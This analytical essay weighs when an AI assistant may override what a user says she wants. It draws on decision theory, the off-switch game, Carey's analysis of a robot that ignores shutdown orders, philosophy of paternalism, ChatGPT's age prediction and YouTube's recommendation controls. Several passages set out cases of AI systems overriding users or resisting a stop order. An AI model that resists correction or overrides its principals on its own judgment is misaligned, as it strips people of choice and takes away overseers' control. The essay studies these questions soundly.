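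LookOut mostly acted where users had stated no preference. A user who opened an email had not told the software to keep the calendar closed, so doing nothing was a neutral default. When a user has stated a preference, the default is to obey it, and overriding it on a guess can incur the extra loss $d$. The thresholds for an override should therefore be higher than those for offering help.

Horvitz's analysis also covers one decision at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note that an early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step. They modelled how long users take to find an error, correct it and redo the work, and used this to decide where an agent should pause for confirmation. In their study, 39 of 48 participants preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. In the flight example, the agent should therefore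 settle the type of fare before it books a hotel around the flight times.

### When departing from an order helps

The formulas above take $p$ as given. Researchers at Berkeley have developed two models of how a system should learn $p$ and when it should defer to the person even if it is fairly confident.

In Milli and colleagues' model of obedience, a robot can gain more by disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, but it also learns that person's values more slowly, because the orders are worse evidence of them. The robot obeys less as it learns, and in the limit it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People rarely pick the wrong language from a menu, so an assistant has little to gain by overriding that choice. It could gain more by overriding choices that people often get wrong, such as technical settings that few of them understand.

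*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to her, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always chooses correctly, waiting has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, the most the robot can expect by deciding alone.

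The earlier losses carry over to this game if obeying the statement is worth 0, a correct override 1 and a wrong one −9. At $p=0.95$, overriding at once is worth $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5$. Waiting is worth 0.95, because she blocks the override whenever it would be wrong. So the robot should wait even though it is 95% sure the override is correct.

This is the asking problem with $c=0$, where the assistant should ask unless it is certain. If taking her attention subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, waiting is worth only 0.45, and overriding at once is slightly better. The robot's deference depends on getting her feedback without such a loss, as later work on the game emphasizes.

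It also depends on her choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the advantage of waiting over its best alternative, here written $W$:

$$W = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

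Here $\dot\pi$ is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices reflect her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

In the example with $p=0.95$ and free feedback, waiting remains better if she answers correctly at least 68% of the time. A person who taps "yes" without reading might do worse.

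A perfectly rational person can still lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

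| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. But if it always asked and said which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. A designer should therefore check whether the assistant could ask a better question before concluding that it should bypass the user. For example, instead of asking only "Switch to German?", the assistant could also explain why it thinks the user might want to.

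### When the system's model of the user is wrong

The argument for departing from orders weakens if the system has misunderstood what the user could want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its account of a person's values. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, but a robot with the error always rates the risky action as better. The robot therefore causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the person can ever gain.

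An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. The faulty robot is certain about the very thing it has wrong, so it treats her order to stop as a mistake. When Carey instead makes the robot stop whenever she tells it to, whatever it believes, she can order the safe action and then shut down a robot that disobeys. Her expected payoff becomes 0.9. (This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.)

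The equivalent for the travel agent would be a payment system that blocks non-refundable purchases until she confirms them. This safeguard would work even if the agent's estimate of $p$ were badly wrong.

Milli and colleagues found that adding irrelevant features to a robot's model of a person's preferences is much safer than leaving out something the person cares about. The extra features make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still eventually gets the full benefit of acting on its own judgment.

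They also propose that the robot obey its first ten orders while recording whether its model could explain each one as the best choice under some set of values. If it often couldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others. An assistant could similarly guess what the user wants for a while before acting on its guesses. If it keeps predicting German and the traveller keeps asking for English, its model may be missing a reason for her choice, such as that she forwards the answers to a friend in London.

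### Costs that nobody has measured

The assumption that a wrong override is nine times as bad as wrong obedience is imprecise. If the true ratio were 5, the threshold would be 0.83, and if it were 20, it would be 0.95. An error of that size could change the decision when $p$ is 0.9, but not when it is 0.34. For most signals that assistants have, even a large error in the ratio wouldn't change the decision. Users can also set thresholds themselves, as LookOut allowed, which avoids having to estimate the ratio but requires them to think about probabilities.

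A single confidence threshold does not work well for every task. Dong and colleagues compared a value-of-information method with fixed thresholds and other rules in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and shopping. In a game that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, the best confidence threshold for one model fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for asking a question rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and at 0.20 it was best to ask nothing.

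Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but lost in this game at the two highest penalties for asking a question. They also applied the same penalty to every question, and they acknowledge that modelling the real burden questions place on people is still an open problem.

### A system that estimates its own probability

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of $p$, which often comes from the same system that would benefit from a high $p$. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and that their confidence fell too little on harder questions.

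An error of that size can change which option is best. With the earlier figures, an assistant that reports 95% confidence should override. But if the true probability is 86%, overriding is the worst of the three options, with an average loss of 1.26, compared with 0.86 for obeying and 0.5 for asking.

Overconfidence may be worse for inferences about users, because these are the model's own conclusions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models judged an answer more accurately when it was presented as the user's than when it was presented as their own. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model how confident it is, which would be easy to do with an inferred preference.

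The confidence a model states may also depend more on the model than on the case. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommenders were more confident when the items they suggested existed in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition. It differed much more between models than between catalogues, so a cutoff of 80 would have mostly separated one company's model from another's.

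Training on relevant data can make inferences about preferences more reliable. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used models to predict which comments Luxembourgish readers would like next. Off-the-shelf models were inaccurate and confident in their errors, but further training made them more accurate and their confidence more informative. The paper warns that these improvements would also make the models more attractive for targeting people.

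It also matters what a test measures, because a model can recommend the right option while giving it a badly wrong probability. A threshold rule needs both to be right. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) separates the flight a model recommends, the probabilities it gives each option and its beliefs about the user, and compares them with those of an ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule.

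### The same mistake for millions of users

The threshold for overriding a statement doesn't depend on how many overrides a service makes, because scale multiplies the expected harm from overriding and from obeying equally. At $p=0.95$, a service that makes 100 million overrides gets 5 million of them wrong, but obeying the statements in those same cases would have been wrong 95 million times.

The main difficulty is that the errors can be concentrated in one group of people. An inference that is right 95% of the time could be right for everyone in 90% of the population and for only half of the other 10%. For that 10%, the average harm is 4.5 from overriding and 0.5 from obeying. A Catalan speaker whose locale signals all point to Spanish belongs to such a group, and an assistant that overrides her stated preference gives her the wrong language every day.

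Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds one robot for many customers. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence about each customer warrants. More uncertainty makes it easier to correct but less useful. An assistant does best to estimate $p$ separately for groups that an overall average lumps together, and to give a user's own correction far more weight than the habits of people like her. If she switches back to Spanish or Catalan even once, that is much better evidence of her preference than her location.

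### Questions tire people

The tables overstate the value of asking someone who faces a hundred questions a day, because they fix $c$ at 0.5 and treat every answer as right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that users' review of agent actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, which some do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

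Fatigue also makes approvals less reliable as evidence of preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadline pressure instead. An agent that counts forty hurried approvals as forty signs that the user trusts its purchases will overestimate $p$ for the next purchase.

One remedy is to look for the answer before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each can search past records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask.

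An agent with other work to do can be better off asking a question early, because it can keep working while it waits, but its question may delay a more urgent one from another agent. In simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the questions reduced average cost by 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

An assistant that chooses its questions well can also ask fewer of them. In a household task with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. Ordinary models also asked less as their reasoning effort increased, but apparently because they spent the effort composing an answer instead of considering whether they had understood the request.

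One question can also settle several decisions. The Berlin table treated each answer separately, but if the traveller's reply governs the next 100 answers she receives, a question with a penalty of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to each. Asking is then worthwhile whenever $p$ is between 0.5% and 99.94%, which includes the case of the visitor on hotel wifi. An assistant that applied this to every setting would ask her too many questions on the first day, so the penalty for each question has to rise with the number she has already answered.

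*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests gathering such decisions in advance. Participants set one rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day begins, and "ask me" is one of the options. A traveller could let her assistant choose restaurants freely but require it to ask her before buying anything she can't return.

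## When protecting the user is the reason for overriding

A user asks a shopping assistant to order cigarettes, and it orders nicotine gum. If it did this because her past purchases suggested she would rather have gum, the justification depends on whether that evidence reached the override threshold. But if the assistant was almost certain she wanted cigarettes and ordered gum because cigarettes are bad for her, better evidence about what she wants can't justify the override.

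Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and most of the classic writing on it concerns laws. An assistant has less power than a state, since a user whose assistant won't buy cigarettes can walk to a shop. But the assistant acts in her name and spends her money, so refusing the order is easier to defend than changing it without telling her.

### Mill's defence of choice

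The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but "not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. By Mill's standard, the assistant could remind the user that she once wanted to quit, but should then place her order.

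Mill rested his case on the consequences for people's lasting interests, not on an abstract right. Much of it depends on his claim that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false and which they are likely to misapply to individuals even when true. An inference from context is a presumption of this kind. For example, an assistant may know that most smokers want to quit but not know that this user is buying the cigarettes for her father.

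This part of the argument gets weaker as systems collect more data about their users. An assistant with two years of someone's conversations has information about her that no Victorian official could have had. But Mill also argued that nobody else has nearly as much interest in a person's well-being as she does, and more data doesn't change that. The shop that runs the assistant may simply earn more on gum. Mill was wary of people who profit from the advice they give, and he accepted restrictions on sellers of alcohol because they gain from drunkenness.

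An override that protects other people doesn't depend on a judgment about what is good for the user. Suppose a phone infers from its speed that its owner is driving and hides her messages, although she has set it to show them. Mill's principle allows this override because other people on the road could be hurt. But she may be riding a bus. A button marked "I'm not driving" lets passengers easily correct the guess, though drivers can press it too.

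### Ignorance and incapacity

Mill made an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the officer should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this exception into a theory. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he calls a choice fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, alcohol, excitement and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. At the extreme, someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt has not chosen to eat arsenic at all.

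Feinberg imagines a Mr. Roe asking his doctor for a harmful drug for different reasons. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and stopping him protects him from his ignorance. If Roe says he wants to be harmed, his choice is so odd that the state may presume something has impaired his judgment and hold him back until someone shows otherwise. The hardest case is when Roe knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug, like nicotine, is dangerous only after decades of use, Feinberg would let him take it. The state may keep reminding smokers of the dangers, and perhaps tax them, but a ban would put the state's judgment of what is worthwhile above theirs.

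The user who wants cigarettes probably resembles this last Mr. Roe, so Feinberg's view would allow reminders but not the gum. Feinberg and Mill differ on how much inconvenience an assistant could add. Mill thought taxing alcohol purely to discourage drinking differed from banning it only in degree, and needed the same justification. Three "Are you sure?" screens would be a small deterrent of the same kind.

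Feinberg distinguishes weak paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not substantially voluntary, from strong paternalism, which overrides choices that are. Philosophers now usually call these soft and hard paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson (2005) describes Feinberg as holding that a harm someone voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Malm (2005) quotes Feinberg's later claim that people are entitled to absolute control over their own domain, "however trivial it may be". On this view, an assistant cannot defend an override on the grounds that it was small and did the user a lot of good.

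Soft paternalism would permit almost anything if a system could treat every choice it judged bad as involuntary. Feinberg therefore insists that the person, or someone else, must be able to rebut the presumption that a choice is involuntary. Any inquiry should determine "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise, and the standard of evidence should be stricter when the presumption is stronger. He requires danger as well as incapacity, since a drunk person should be free to walk home along a safe road. Suppose an assistant infers from a user's typing at 2 a.m. that she is drunk. It would have grounds to hold back a furious email to her employer until she confirms that she wants to send it, but no grounds to change the music she asked for.

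Even with these limits, a lot depends on who decides that someone is incapable. Mill excluded whole peoples from his principle, calling them barbarians, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to improve them.

### Means and ends

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Richard Thaler, an economist, proposed a compromise they call libertarian paternalism. They would steer people towards better choices with nudges, such as warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, while leaving them free to choose something else.

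Their case relies on evidence that people make predictable mistakes. Sunstein (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, cites a study in which smokers thought their own risk was below average, even though they did not underestimate the danger to smokers in general. Many people also pay bank overdraft fees because they aren't thinking about them. Taking a survey about the fees made people less likely to incur one the following month.

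In such cases, as Sunstein, in *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, puts it, people's means do not promote their own ends. Correcting the means can then be a way of respecting the ends. Suppose a user tells an assistant to buy the cheapest printer because she wants to spend as little as possible on printing. The cheapest costs €60 and uses 10 cents of ink per page. Another costs €150 and uses 2 cents. The second becomes cheaper overall after

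$$\frac{150-60}{0.10-0.02} = 1{,}125 \text{ pages}.$$

If she prints 1,000 pages a year, the cheap printer she asked for will end up costing her more after just over a year, but if she prints 100, that will take more than eleven years. The assistant may not know how much she prints, but she can tell it in a few seconds once it mentions the cost of ink.

Sunstein likewise treats disclosure as the natural first response when people overlook something. He doesn't think it always works, partly because people revise their beliefs less readily after bad news than after good news. He is willing to consider mandates, such as fuel-economy standards, where the benefits far exceed the costs. He calls such standards hard paternalism but argues that they serve drivers' own aim of keeping their total costs down.

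More recently, *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) has described when each approach is best for people's welfare. Nudges have an advantage over mandates when people want different things. The case for a mandate is stronger when nearly everyone is making the same mistake. If people differ and are well informed and unbiased, it makes sense to leave them alone. An assistant can sometimes tell which of these situations it is in. Nearly everyone who types a wrong digit in a bank account number would want it corrected, but people who ask for blunt criticism differ in how much of it they can take.

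An override is hard to defend as a nudge. Preselecting the better printer for someone who hasn't chosen is a nudge, but buying it for someone who asked for the other one is closer to a mandate, even if she can send it back. Sunstein's 2013 article is also explicitly limited to governments and leaves aside paternalism by employers, doctors and other private actors. A printer company's assistant might recommend whichever machine uses more ink because the company profits from selling it.

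It is sometimes hard to tell whether a user wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The smoker might want cigarettes to relax, in which case there may be better ways, or she might simply enjoy smoking. If an assistant can treat any request as a poor means to some deeper end, there is no limit on what it may override.

### Which choices reveal welfare

Economists face a version of this problem because they often assume that whatever people choose is good for them. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five situations where the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and tradeoffs between the present and the future.

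Passive choice is the most relevant to software. At four American companies that changed the default for their retirement plans, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled after six months when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled automatically. The employees can't have had such different views about retirement, so many of them must have stayed with the default. YouTube's figures for dubbed viewing may also reflect the default rather than what viewers prefer.

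The problem of timing can be shown with a small model in which a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Beshears and colleagues give her a task that costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. While the task is still some way off, both amounts lie in the future, and its value to her is

$$-\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(6) = +1.$$

When the time comes to do it, the effort is no longer in the future, and the value is

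$$-4 + \tfrac12(6) = -1.$$

So she plans to do the task and then doesn't. The reverse happens with cigarettes. If smoking brings a pleasure of 4 now and a harm of 6 later, she plans not to smoke and then smokes. Her choices contradict each other, and we can't tell from the model which of them reflects her interests without assuming more about what those interests are.

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate normative preferences, none of which they consider sufficient alone. One is to make people choose without a default. When one company required new employees to decide about its retirement plan within 30 days, about 95% did, and the enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment. Another is to give more weight to experienced choosers. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the new holders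 are making mistakes, since they are unlikely to want to pay late fees. By the same reasoning, a setting that a user keeps after trying several alternatives is better evidence of her preferences than one she picked on her first day.

They also give some weight to what people say about themselves, which economists have traditionally dismissed as cheap talk. In the American data they cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year in an attempt to quit. Ignoring this evidence would make the smokers' purchases look more like settled preferences than they are.

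Most of the five warning signs count against inferences from behaviour, because clicks are quick, often passive and heavily influenced by what the service displays. Statements can have the same faults, for example when a user picks an option from a confusing menu. But the list supports holding a user to her considered statements at least as much as it supports overriding them.

Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments advise people only when several measures of their interests agree, and that people be free to ignore the advice. When the measures conflict, they think governments should not intervene. The measures conflict for the smoker, because she says she wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes.

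### A request to be held to a plan

An override is easiest to justify if the user asked for it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A user could similarly tell her assistant, "don't order cigarettes for me, even if I ask". If she later asks for cigarettes, the assistant has to go against either that instruction or her new request. Without "even if I ask", she has stated a goal but hasn't asked anyone to stop her, so the assistant should do no more than remind her of it.

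The earlier self isn't necessarily the real one. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research that found people who indulge themselves tend to regret it at first, but after enough time has passed, it is the prudent people who have regrets. Someone who gave her assistant strict spending rules at 30 might think at 60 that she should have gone on more holidays.

Mill was reluctant to let people bind themselves permanently. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the freedom to choose can't justify giving that freedom up. He also doubted that any commitments, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. So the user should be able to cancel her instruction, but the instruction has no effect if she can cancel it in the same sentence as her request for cigarettes.

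Most of this problem is solved if she agrees in advance that any cancellation takes effect after a day. In the model above, this delay moves both the pleasure and the harm into the future, where cigarettes have a value of −1, so she would leave the instruction in place. If she still wants cigarettes a day later, her preference has probably changed. The assistant never has to decide whether her earlier or later preference is right. It would also be sensible to give the instruction an end date, after which the assistant asks whether to renew it.

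### Systems that change what people want

All of this assumes that a user's interests exist independently of the system trying to serve them, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that they often don't. People's short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and broader values all change through interaction with other people and with technology. Even asking people what they prefer can change the answer, because they often work out a preference on the spot.

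A protective override can change what the user prefers, which makes it harder to check whether the override was right. Suppose a news app infers that reading about war is making a user miserable, and fills her feed with gardening. Three months later she clicks on gardening and says she likes the app. That might mean the app was right about what she would prefer, or that she has got used to what it shows her. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Those are also the cases in which a system is most likely to favor its own inference over what the user said.

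Obeying her would have shaped her preferences too, since another three months of war reporting might have strengthened the habit. Kanwal and Tran don't think a system can avoid influencing people altogether. They point out that public health campaigns deliberately try to change what smokers want. One of their proposed tests for influence is whether people endorse the result on reflection, but the same influence can shape that reflection. Asking her before changing her feed would therefore be more informative than asking afterwards.

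*Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* denies that constructed preferences justify paternalism, which seems right for most software. If the user's surroundings partly shaped her liking for war reporting, they also partly shaped her liking for gardening, and the company had more control over her liking for gardening.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT's age prediction is the clearest large-scale case of a protective override. A user's declared birth date helps determine which of their preferences ChatGPT will honour. If someone gives an adult's birth date and asks for a violent role play, ChatGPT may still refuse because the software has estimated that she is 15.

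OpenAI began using its age prediction system on its consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the system's signals as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. When the system isn't confident or has too little information, it applies the safer experience.

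Since August, that experience has been a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that this version is the default for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role play, and the model should not call itself a friend or suggest it has feelings.

An age prediction can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months. She then gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT inviting her to verify her age, and her account stays active whether or not she does. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. Some adults could avoid age prediction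 by verifying first, but OpenAI doesn't offer verification to every account.

Mill's exception for children covers the override when the age prediction is right. He left the age of adulthood to the law, which has to set a cutoff. A thoughtful 17-year-old may choose more voluntarily, in Feinberg's sense, than many adults do, but OpenAI can't easily measure that.

When ChatGPT wrongly predicts that an adult is a teenager, the best defence of restricting her is Feinberg's allowance for temporary interference while someone establishes the facts. ChatGPT's appeal process fits this fairly well, because it checks the user's age and not the wisdom of her requests. But an adult who won't send a selfie or an ID could stay in the teen version indefinitely, unless the prediction changes. Feinberg worried that it might be too much to expect the person being held back to prove his own case, and wanted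 a tribunal to consider evidence from any source.

The appeal route also works well only when ChatGPT has put an adult in the teen version, since she has a reason to verify her age. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult usually has a reason not to verify his, and a parent can't do it for him, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

### Adults among the flagged accounts

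OpenAI does not say in its announcement or on its help page how often age prediction mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The numbers here are therefore invented to illustrate why even an accurate system can restrict many adults.

Suppose that minors hold 10% of accounts, and that the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Of 10,000 accounts, 1,000 belong to minors, and the system flags 900 of them. It also flags 450 of the 9,000 adults. The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is

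$$\frac{450}{900+450} = \frac13.$$

A user who hears that the system wrongly flags only 5% of adults might expect 5% of flagged accounts to be mistakes. The share is much larger because there are nine adults for every minor. It depends heavily on that ratio:

| Accounts held by minors | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 270 | 30 | 485 | 64% |
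| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 33% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 18% |

OpenAI could flag fewer adults by requiring a higher probability that a user is a minor before it acts. Suppose a stricter cutoff flagged 1% of adults and 60% of minors. Among 10,000 accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, adults would make up 90 of the 690 flagged accounts, or 13%, but the system would miss 400 minors instead of 100.

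The choice between the two cutoffs depends on the accounts that only the looser one flags. Minors hold 300 of these and adults hold 360, so the minors' share is about 45%, well below their 67% share of all the accounts that the looser cutoff flags. Flagging these extra accounts is worthwhile only if failing to protect a minor is more than 1.2 times as bad as restricting an adult (360 divided by 300). Many people would readily agree that it is, given that the adult can appeal, but they might not if the restriction were a locked account.

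Repeating the prediction increases the number of adults wrongly flagged. If each monthly update had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a given adult, about 5.8% of adults would be flagged at least once within a year. This is a good reason for OpenAI to stop predicting once someone has verified her age.

The mistakes probably also affect some users more than others. A teacher who opened her account last month and uses it to plan algebra lessons may look much like a pupil. In her case, the signals are the sort of general presumption that Mill expected outsiders to misapply.

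Other services have similar systems. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* compares ChatGPT's system to YouTube's, which also infers age from how people use the service. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), YouTube's system wrongly caught "countless" accounts belonging to adults. That suggests a real problem, but we can't calculate an error rate from it. Meta announced in 2025 that Instagram would begin testing AI in the US to find suspected teenagers who had listed an adult birthday and move them to its more restricted Teen Accounts.

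### Privacy and child safety

The main objection to age prediction is that it examines everyone to find the minors. In the example with minors at 10%, the system analyses the habits of 9,000 adults, and 450 of them must then choose between sending a stranger an image of their face or ID and accepting a version designed for teenagers. Feinberg made a related argument against laws on private morality, which the authorities could enforce only by looking into people's locked rooms. He was writing about conduct that harms nobody, so the argument has less force when children may be at risk. But what people ask a chatbot can be at least as private as what they do at home.

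Biometric Update adds that the system gathers more and more data, which is also useful for improving the model, and that OpenAI describes the selfie check without plainly calling it biometric or facial recognition. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on to OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Still, an adult who objects to the analysis has to give Persona a selfie or ID to stop it.

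OpenAI calls age verification a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The company announced the policy after lawsuits and news reports accused ChatGPT and other chatbots of playing a role in teenagers' suicides. If a chatbot contributes to even a few deaths, preventing them justifies asking many adults for unnecessary selfies. But the number of deaths or injuries the teen version prevents is unknown, and teenagers mistaken for adults don't benefit from it.

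Defenders of prediction can also argue that the alternatives have drawbacks. A 13-year-old can easily type a false birth date, so relying on declared ages mainly protects honest children. Requiring ID from everyone would catch more of those who lie, but in the example, all 9,000 adults would have to show documents instead of 450.

OpenAI has reasons besides protecting teenagers for wanting to know users' ages. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* notes that the company had announced plans to give adults some content it previously restricted, which required a way to identify them. Age prediction lets ChatGPT honour more of those adults' stated preferences. OpenAI also says that it shows no ads in the teen version, so it has little commercial reason to misclassify adults as teenagers. It has more reason to overlook teenagers who pass for adults,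 and users are least likely to report that error.

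## Recommender systems that rank behaviour above what users say

OpenAI designed age prediction to override some users' declared ages. A recommender system can also override what users say they want without anyone deciding that it should, because their statements may be only one influence on a score built from predicted engagement.

### A dislike in a weighted sum

Suppose a user has pressed "Not interested" on several sports-betting videos. Her app scores each video by adding the minutes it expects her to watch, 5 times the probability that she will like it and 10 times the probability that she will share it. It then subtracts 20 times the probability that she will press "Not interested". With invented weights and predictions, two videos might score as follows:

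| | Betting video | Gardening video |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 6 minutes: +6.0 | 3 minutes: +3.0 |
| Like | 10%: +0.5 | 20%: +1.0 |
| Share | 5%: +0.5 | 2%: +0.2 |
| "Not interested" | 10%: −2.0 | 1%: −0.2 |
| **Score** | **5.0** | **4.0** |

The betting video comes first. Her earlier presses did lower its score, by 1.8 points if they raised the last probability from 1% to 10%. But the gardening video would overtake it only if that probability rose above 15%, which may never happen because people often scroll past things they dislike without opening a menu to complain.

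The company could double the penalty, which would put gardening ahead by 3.8 to 3.0. A betting video she was likely to watch for seven minutes would still outrank the gardening video. Only a rule that removes betting videos before the app adds up the scores would reliably keep them out. The weights act as an override threshold, but they balance her dislike against minutes of viewing rather than against the harm each kind of mistake would do her.

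Real rankers use many more predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's algorithm of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement. One was staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, which a user might do because she is fascinated, appalled or away from her screen.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

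In 2022 the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser published a large experiment on whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension, which put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the method, the extension randomly assigned what the button did. For four groups it sent YouTube a different signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". For a control group it sent nothing. (Another group saw no button at all.)

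Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video. Research assistants then looked at 44,434 pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Mozilla published the percentage of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, and Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, gave the underlying rates:

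| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among pairs assessed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column are much higher than a typical user would have seen, because Mozilla gave its assistants many pairs that were likely to be similar. Across all recommendations, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates a rate of about 2.3% for the control group. The comparison between groups is more useful than the rates, and it shows that even the most effective button stopped less than half of the recommendations it could have.

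Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people about their attempts to control what YouTube recommended. DataEthics.eu reports that 39.3% of them felt the controls had made no difference. The survey was open to volunteers and began by asking about a time respondents had tried to change their recommendations, so it probably attracted people who were already annoyed. It is therefore more useful for understanding their experiences than for estimating how common frustration is among users.

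YouTube replied that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work. In a statement that 9to5Google reprinted, a spokesperson said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers.

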